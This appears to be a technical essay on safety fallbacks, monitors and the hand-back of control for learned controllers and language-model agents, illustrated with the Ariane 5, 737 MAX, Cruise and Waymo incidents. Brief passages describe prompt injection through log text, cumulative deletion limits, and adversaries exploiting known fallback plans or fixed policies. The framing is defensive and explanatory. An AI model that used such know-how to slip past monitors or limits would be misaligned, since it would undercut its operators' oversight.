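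Engineers can make tampering visible by giving each entry a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the operator should regularly copy the newest hash to a system the attacker cannot reach. Hashes do not show whether an entry was true when it was written, and an independent measurement is the better check for that. Engineers compared the velocities Apollo 6 recorded on board with ground tracking, and the largest difference in any direction at third-stage cutoff was 1.85 m/s.

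Even in a write-protected log, an error message or customer comment can contain a prompt injection, and a language-model agent would read it just as it was getting its permissions back. The program should therefore give the agent only counts, step numbers and fixed status codes.

### Handing authority back

When the monitor has established that the phase is over, it should estimate the state afresh. Suppose the log implies a deviation of 6 with a standard deviation of 3, and a new measurement gives 9 with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate weights each value by one over its variance:

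(6/9 + 9/1) / (1/9 + 1/1) = 8.7

Its standard deviation is about 0.95. The two values differ by 3, which is unsurprising because the standard deviation of their difference is 3.2. If they differed by 12, one of them would probably be wrong, and averaging them would hide the problem. In that case, the monitor should keep the fallback in control and look for a third source.

Next, the monitor should compare the estimate with the correction capacity. With the capacity of 15 used earlier, a deviation of 8.7 is safe even after a margin of 2.33 standard deviations raises it to 10.9. An estimate of 14 with the same uncertainty would fail, because the margin raises it to 16.2. The monitor also needs a current figure for the capacity, which may have shrunk during the phase. For example, a rocket that has lost an engine or burned extra fuel can correct less than its designers assumed.

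The learned controller can then regain authority in steps. At first it proposes commands that are not carried out, and the monitor checks that they are within the permitted limits. The controller then gets a small range of action, and later its normal range. An agent locked out of a database might first get permission to read it, then to make changes that can be undone.

Giving the controller too little authority can also be dangerous. With a limit of 0.1 per step, it would need 87 steps to remove a deviation of 8.7. If errors grow by 10% per step, that deviation grows by 0.87 in the next step, so even a limit of 0.5 would let it grow. Gradual hand-back suits systems whose errors grow slowly. When errors grow fast, the fallback should reduce the deviation before handing over full control.

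### Commands that had no effect

A controller that keeps running while something else is in control can cause a jump when it regains control. Many controllers contain an *integral term*, a running total of past errors, which lets them correct for a steady push such as a crosswind. In *windup*, this total keeps growing while the controller's commands have no effect, so when the controller regains control, it responds to errors it could not correct earlier.

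Suppose a controller calculates its command as

u = 0.5·e + I

where e is the current error and I is the integral term, which grows by 0.1·e at each step. During a 25-step phase the error stays at 2, and the fixed plan sends a command of 1. By the end of the phase, I has grown from 0 to 5. The controller's first command after hand-back is then 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 6, six times the command the machine was receiving a moment earlier. The system will probably overshoot, because the integral term shrinks only when the error changes sign.

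The usual remedy is to have the controller track the command that the machine actually received, v. At each step it updates the integral term by

0.1·e + k·(v − u)

where k sets how strongly it tracks. With k = 0.5, the extra term pulls u towards v until the integral term settles at 0.4, and the first command after hand-back is 1.4. A simpler method is to set I just before hand-back so that u equals v. In this example that makes I zero, and there is no jump at all.

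The Saturn V's steering equations avoided windup because they needed only the present position and velocity. Neural networks with a memory of earlier steps can have a problem similar to windup, since their internal state may reflect commands that never took effect. Developers should feed such a network the commands the machine actually received and include takeovers in its training, so that it learns how to handle them. Similarly, if a language-model agent's conversation contains a proposed deletion that the surrounding program blocked, the agent may go on as if the deletion had happened. Before the agent resumes, the program should report to it which calls ran and what state they left.

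### Retraining the controller before it returns

In early Simplex systems, a learned controller that had proposed an unsafe command stayed off until a person re-enabled it. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrained the learned controller while the fallback controller was in charge, then gave it back control automatically.

During this time the neural network runs in *shadow mode*, proposing commands that the machine does not carry out. At each step a program simulates what one proposed command would have done. If the command would have taken the machine outside the fallback's safe set, the program records a large penalty. Otherwise it records a reward that depends on performance. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights. The researchers found that it helped to keep the samples from the original training, add random noise to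 the proposals, and also collect samples while the network was in control.

They tried two rules for switching back. One simulates the network for several steps and returns authority only if the monitor would not have to intervene. The other waits until the machine is well clear of the boundary where the fallback takes over. When their simulated rover was at top speed, the fallback took over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The network got control back only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between these distances prevented rapid switching. It is also likely to waste less time than the fixed waiting period that Jäger and colleagues used for their delivery robot.

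The rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the program about 71,000 steps in which to retrain the network. The researchers then tested versions of the network, without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
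| Proposed an unsafe command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates improved the network more than another 3 million steps of ordinary training did, probably because the updates concentrated on situations in which the network had just made a mistake.

The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can be dangerous, and the controller cannot take back a dose, so the fallback switched off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the first network. It proposed an unsafe dose in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network did so in none.

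These results come from simulations in which the program could predict the effect of each proposed command. The rover also met the same obstacles in training and testing. Bansal and colleagues point out that the two controllers in this design share information only about low-level control, so the design offers little guidance for correcting a system that misreads camera images.

Retraining also changes the controller, so the version that resumes control after a failover is not the one developers tested. After 20,000 updates, the rover proposed fewer unsafe commands, but it ran out of time more often and its average reward was slightly worse. Phan and colleagues could accept such changes because the fallback remained ready to take over. If the next phase has no reliable fallback, developers should freeze the new version and test it before giving it control.

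### What engineers can learn from a fixed plan

Deviations recorded during one fixed plan can improve the model used to make the next. The *Saturn V Flight Evaluation Trend Report* (1970) shows that the first-stage engines on Apollo 8 and Apollo 9 averaged about 0.8% and 1.2% less thrust than predicted. Their first stages shut down 2.42 and 2.8 seconds late. Engineers lowered the thrust forecast before Apollo 10, probably in response, and on that flight and the next three, the first stage shut down within 0.75 seconds of the latest prediction. The first two Saturn V flights had also been within about a second, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

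The engineers could make this correction because the thrust error appeared on every flight, whatever the steering. They could not learn from the same records whether a different tilt program would have been better, because no rocket had flown one.

Statisticians have a method for judging a new policy from an old policy's records, called *importance weighting*. Suppose the log contains n decisions. In each one the system was in state s, took action a and received reward r. The estimated average reward of the new policy is the mean of

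r × p_new(a|s) / p_log(a|s)

where p_log(a|s) is the probability with which the old policy chose that action in that state, and p_new(a|s) is the probability with which the new one would choose it. The fraction gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often.

For example, suppose the old policy chose action A 80% of the time and B 20%, and A earned 1 and B earned 2. The new policy would choose each half the time. In 100 decisions, the 80 uses of A have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the 20 uses of B have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is

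(80 × 1 × 0.625 + 20 × 2 × 2.5) / 100 = 1.5

which is the right answer.

Now suppose the log comes from a fixed plan that always chose A. All 100 entries have a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether B earned 2 or destroyed the machine, because the log contains no entry for B. The average weight can be used to detect this problem. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5 because half of what the new policy would do is missing from the data. A larger log from the same plan would not help, because it would still contain no uses of B.

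Rare actions are nearly as difficult. If the old policy chose B once in 1,000 decisions, each use of B would have a weight of 500. About 37% of logs with 1,000 decisions would contain no use of B, and those logs would give an estimate near 0.5. A log with one use would give 1.5, and a log with two would give 2.5. The problem is worse for sequences of decisions because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten actions in a row, that sequence has a weight of 1,024.

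Training directly on the fallback's actions has a related weakness. Phan and colleagues tested this by training networks to keep a simulated pendulum upright, using a million steps for each of two versions of the training. In one version, the fallback replaced each unsafe command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unsafe command and the run ended safely. With two different learning algorithms, the networks trained on replacements later proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. This is probably because the replacements showed the network good commands but not how bad its own commands were. A log that leaves out the rejected commands would lack the same information.

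### Ways to learn about the alternatives

Recording the learned controller's shadow commands partly fills this gap. Engineers can count how often it proposes commands outside the permitted limits during the high-risk phase, without any risk to the machine. A controller that proposed a forbidden command in 30 of 1,000 phases is clearly not ready, but proposing none does not show that it would have completed the phase safely. If the machine had carried out the controller's first command that differed from the plan, every later state would have been different, and the log has no proposals for those states.

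A simulator can show where the controller's own commands would have led. Engineers can use the log to set the simulator's disturbances and check that it reproduces the recorded flights before they try other commands in it. However, agreement with the recorded flights is evidence of the simulator's accuracy only for commands like those in the plan. A simulator might match a hundred rocket flights near zero angle of attack and still be wrong about the loads at 6 degrees. Neural Simplex limits this problem by simulating a single step from a measured state, but one step is too short to reveal slow drift.

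The third option is to try the alternatives where a mistake is easy to correct. In a low-risk phase, a controller could choose B at random in 5% of decisions and record that probability. Two thousand decisions would contain about 100 uses of B, each with a weight of 10 if the new policy would choose B half the time. The result applies to the high-risk phase only if B has similar effects there. Trials of steering in near-vacuum provide no information about air loads, but trials of a copying command on unimportant records may be a good guide to its effect on important ones.

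Engineers can sometimes compare alternatives within the high-risk phase by approving two complete plans and choosing one at random before it starts. Reviewers have still checked every action, and the log contains data on both plans. This works for comparing speed or final drift, but not for comparing rare disasters, which would again take tens of thousands of runs.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in electricity supply, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system's operation and follow its performance after sale. Providers and organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

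These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU's amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these articles because the EU regulates them separately. An agent that migrates an ordinary company's database would usually not count as high-risk.

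In countries that have adopted it, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a *data storage system for automated driving* in cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without constant supervision by the driver. The device must record when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or suffers a severe failure. Each entry needs a date and time and, where relevant, a reason. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation, and the device may overwrite only the oldest entries, and only when it is full.

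The UN rule therefore covers mode changes and their triggers well, which helps investigators work out whether the driver or the car was in control before a crash. It does not require this device to record the expected state or commands the system evaluated but did not send. The AI Act leaves the exact contents of most logs to the provider. A company that wants to repair a task or retrain a controller from its logs will have to record more than either law requires.

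## Conditions under which the restriction fails

A fixed plan can fail because the monitor misjudges the phase, drift exceeds what can be corrected, an agent ignores a written instruction, or the log records too little to learn from. It can also fail when a machine carries out its prescribed response correctly, as in several accidents that investigators have reconstructed in detail.

### An event the plan does not cover

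On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

This second movement was a preset response. After a collision, the car's software chose a response based on its estimate of the severity, which depended partly on which side of the car was hit. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software identified a side impact, for which the response was to move to the outermost lane and stop there, out of traffic. This account comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

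The software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to determine where the impact was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but its map marked the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

The plan therefore contained a suitable branch, the emergency stop, but no branch for being unsure where the person was. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's car was trying to reach a stopped position that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of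 a crash, so the remaining risk may not be as low as possible.

The car had enough information to stay put. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, lost track of her after a collision a few feet away, and then detected its own impact. During the drag, her legs were visible to a side camera, and one wheel spun because her body resisted the movement. The car began its final stop only when the wheel sensors gave conflicting readings, 5.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

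Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. Cruise's remote operators connected within 5 seconds, but the car was already moving. Waiting blocks a lane, but even a small chance that someone is underneath the car justifies it. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged the company to have its cars pull over at once.

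Cruise's staff also abandoned a written plan that night, the company's playbook for serious incidents. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff dropped it because it required too much manual work. Interview notes suggest that remote operators saw the car pulling over and heard the bumps. The wider response team learned of the dragging only at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours later. Regular drills could have shown that the playbook was too laborious to follow in a crisis, though they would have taken some staff time.

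### A plan carried over from another system

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traces the loss to a function that the rocket did not need.

The function aligned the rocket's inertial unit, and its results were meaningful only while the rocket stood on the pad. On the older Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let engineers restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, apparently because they did not want to change software that worked.

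The software converted a number that depended on horizontal speed to a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit nearly 37 seconds after the ignition command. The prescribed response to any such error was to report a failure, save the details and shut the unit down.

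The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist, the angle of attack rose above 20 degrees, and the air loads tore the rocket apart.

Engineers had known that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the computer's workload within a limit of 80%. They reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But nobody compared the values with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

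Lions concludes that a ground test with simulated accelerations from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real unit in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use a software model instead. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

The inquiry recommends switching off functions that a flight does not need, listing the assumptions that software makes about its inputs, and testing with the actual trajectory. Removing old code can introduce new faults, so the engineers had some reason to leave it alone. Realistic tests need expensive equipment, and the test signals would have been less precise than the real ones. Testing with the actual trajectory still looks like the measure most worth its expense, because it would have revealed the fault even if nobody had suspected the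 variable involved.

Engineers face a similar problem when they replace one learned controller with another and keep the old limits. Suppose a person watching an agent's log needs 20 seconds to notice and stop a bad sequence. An agent that makes one call a second will make about 20 calls before the person stops it, and a replacement five times as fast will make about 100.

### A fallback that shares the fault

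Ariane 5 carried a second inertial unit in case the first failed. The second unit had identical hardware and software and measured the same motion, so it exceeded the same limit. It shut down about 0.05 seconds before the active unit, which left the main computer with no working backup.

Duplicate units protect well against random faults such as a broken component. Suppose a random fault disables a unit on 1 flight in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both units fail on 1 flight in a million. Suppose also that 1 flight in 10,000 meets a condition that the shared software cannot handle. The chance of losing both units rises to about 101 in a million. With a third identical unit, the chance of losing all three would still be about 100 in a million.

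Shutting down a unit after a random fault is sensible because its backup is probably healthy. Lions found that the Ariane programme had designed mainly for random hardware failures and assumed that software was correct until someone showed otherwise. As a result, an error in an unnecessary calculation shut down two working units.

The inquiry recommends that sensors never stop sending their best estimate. That rule alone is not enough, since Schiaparelli crashed after its software kept using a bad estimate of the lander's tilt. Sensors should also mark doubtful data, and the receiving program needs a prepared response to that mark. Ariane's main computer could not tell a diagnostic message from a measurement.

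Designers can look for shared faults by listing everything the main controller and the fallback have in common, such as sensors, software, power supply and training data. They can then test both on the same extreme inputs to see whether they fail together.

The usual remedy is to build the fallback differently, which means developing and testing two designs. Both can still contain the same mistake if they follow the same specification. The supplier of Ariane's inertial units followed its specification, which did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, and a second supplier working from the same document would have lacked it too. Two neural networks with different structures can also fail on the same inputs if their developers trained them on the same data. A simple hand-written fallback avoids the problem of shared training data, but it can still fail together with the network if both depend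 on the same camera.

### A limit on each action but not on their total

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. It turned the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, at 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, a maximum of 2.5 degrees. This limited each movement, but if the pilots reversed it with their trim switches and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS could act again 5 seconds after they released the switches. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

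On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the other. According to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT (2019), the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain reversed most of each movement, but after he handed over the controls, the first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

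The danger comes from the sum of the movements. If the pilots remove r degrees after each activation, the stabiliser's total nose-down movement just after activation n is

2.5n − r(n − 1)

The stabiliser's full nose-down travel was just under 5 degrees, so small corrections soon left it at its limit:

| Activation | Pilots remove 2.5° each time | Pilots remove 1° | Pilots remove 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
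| First | 2.5° | 2.5° | 2.5° |
| Second | 2.5° | 4° | 4.5° |
| Third | 2.5° | At the limit | At the limit |

Three activations, with short corrections between them, take less than a minute.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would undo each movement before the next, as in the first column. Calculating the other two columns would have shown how much depended on that assumption. Boeing also had good reason to repeat the analysis after it raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. The last warning came the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same problem and its crew landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

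The US aviation regulator approved revised software in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. The new version compares the readings of the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It allows one activation for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome the movement by pulling on the control column. The drawback is that a single bad sensor now leaves the aircraft without MCAS.

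A per-call limit on database deletions has the same weakness. If an agent may delete at most 10 records per call, it can still empty a table of 240,000 customer records in 24,000 calls, which takes less than seven hours at one call per second. A limit of 100 deletions for the whole phase would prevent this. Neither the agent's actions nor routine corrections by other people should be able to reset that limit, since the pilots' own corrections allowed MCAS to act again. However, a legitimate large job will also reach the limit and have to wait for someone to approve more deletions.

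### A response that is safe for one machine but not for hundreds

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote operator to confirm that it can cross, a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed.

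One car that waits half a minute for an answer does little harm. But if 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer only 40 a minute. Cars rarely wait long when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars that block traffic may also cause more requests.

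Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation rule. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55.

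Cancelling new rides does not move a car that is already blocking a junction, and the city's records suggest that the suspension did not solve the problem quickly. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

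A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them in total, mostly on hold. The hotline, which was supposed to help clear the road, was therefore overloaded too. SFMTA cautions that staff did not report every incident and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

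In January 2026, Waymo's representative told the regulator that stopped cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). City supervisors questioned the company again in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and agreed that the city's emergency crews were having to move too many of its cars.

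Waymo had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Waymo could also have estimated how many requests a large power cut would produce and compared that number with its operators' capacity.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This shortens the queue but means fewer human checks at dark junctions, where a mistaken crossing could injure someone. San Francisco wants regulators to require joint exercises with public agencies and emergency plans that account for fleet size. Waymo could also limit the number of cars in service to what its operators could handle in an emergency, but many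 cars might then sit idle on ordinary days.

Cruise's car should have waited for an operator, but waiting caused much of the trouble for Waymo's cars. Collisions with pedestrians seldom happen to many cars at once, so operators can answer quickly, and moving too soon can kill. A power cut affects every car in the area at the same time, so operators may take longer to answer. Designers choosing a safe response should therefore estimate how many machines may need it at once.

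Software plans that end with "stop and call an engineer" have the same problem. If a network fault interrupts 200 database migrations and each takes 15 minutes to check, one engineer would need 50 hours to check them all.

### An opponent who knows the plan

The restriction can fail when an adversary knows the plan, because an adversary, unlike the wind, can prepare for it. Suppose a company locks its software agent out of the database every Sunday night and has one engineer on call to handle problems by hand. An attacker who knows this has good reason to strike then. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, knowing that the cars would respond by staying still.

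The concern that a fixed plan for a high-risk phase helps an attacker rests mainly on argument, because there seems to be no good study of how much it helps. The closest evidence is about fixed policies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo chose every move in response to the current board, so a controller can be exploitable even when it adapts to its opponent's moves.

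One defence is to choose at random between approved plans just before the phase, which also lets engineers compare them. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time against the plan the attacker prepared for, and 10% of the time against any other. The attacker's success rate falls from 80% with one known plan to 45% with two equally likely plans and 27.5% with four.

Using four plans instead of one means that reviewers have to check and rehearse all four, and each has to be safe when nobody is attacking. Keeping a single plan secret takes less work, but fewer people can then look for mistakes in it. Operators should also watch for repeated entries into the restricted mode when no danger is present, because someone may be triggering it on purpose.

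### What carries over to learned controllers

Most of these failures involved conventional software. Ariane's inertial units and MCAS contained no learned components. Cruise's cars used deep learning to predict how people and vehicles would move, but the pull-over that dragged the pedestrian was a preset response.

The faults were mainly in the specifications, fallbacks, limits and human support. A learned controller needs all of these too, so it can fail in the same ways. Training may make some failures more likely. A controller rewarded for each permitted action may learn to repeat that action until the combined effect is harmful, whereas MCAS repeated its action to the point of harm only when a sensor was faulty.

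Some of the remedies are harder to apply to neural networks. Ariane's engineers could list the seven variables that might cause an error, but nobody can write such a list for a large neural network. Even if every input is within its tested range, the combination may be new. Investigators could also reproduce Ariane's failure by rerunning its software. A language-model agent's output is often generated partly at random, so the agent may behave correctly when engineers repeat the situation in which it failed.

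These accidents also don't show how often fixed responses fail, with or without a learned controller, because investigators report on crashes and seldom on the many phases in which a fixed response worked.

### Would adaptive control have done better?

Defenders of fixed plans can reply that an adaptive controller might have failed in the same situations, and for Ariane 5 this is convincing. The rocket was already under closed-loop control, and it made its fatal turn in response to false data. A better steering program might have rejected the data, but with both inertial units shut down, it would have had no reliable measurement to steer by.

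The reply also holds fairly well for Cruise, because the adaptive part of the car's software had made mistakes before the preset response began. Cruise acknowledges, citing Exponent's analysis, that the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian pointed to a possible collision, but that the planning software did not account for one. The car would have avoided contact by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before. An adaptive controller with the same map and the same wrong position for the pedestrian might also have moved after the impact. The accident is therefore better evidence for a different fixed rule, to stay stopped after hitting a person, than for more adaptation.

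On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the adaptive controllers. The crew that flew the Lion Air plane the day before it crashed stopped MCAS from repeatedly moving the stabilizer, but the crews on the two fatal flights could not recover. More adaptive software would probably also have failed if it had relied on the same single sensor. Comparing the two sensors and limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in total were more important than making MCAS more adaptive.

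The Waymo stoppage is the clearest case in which the restriction did harm. The cars could usually cross dark junctions, and fewer confirmation requests would have shortened the queue. However, the 7,000 successful crossings may include many that an operator confirmed, so they do not show how safely the cars would have crossed alone. Waymo had good reason to relax the confirmation rule during a large power cut, but it would need a separate record of unconfirmed crossings to justify dropping the rule altogether.
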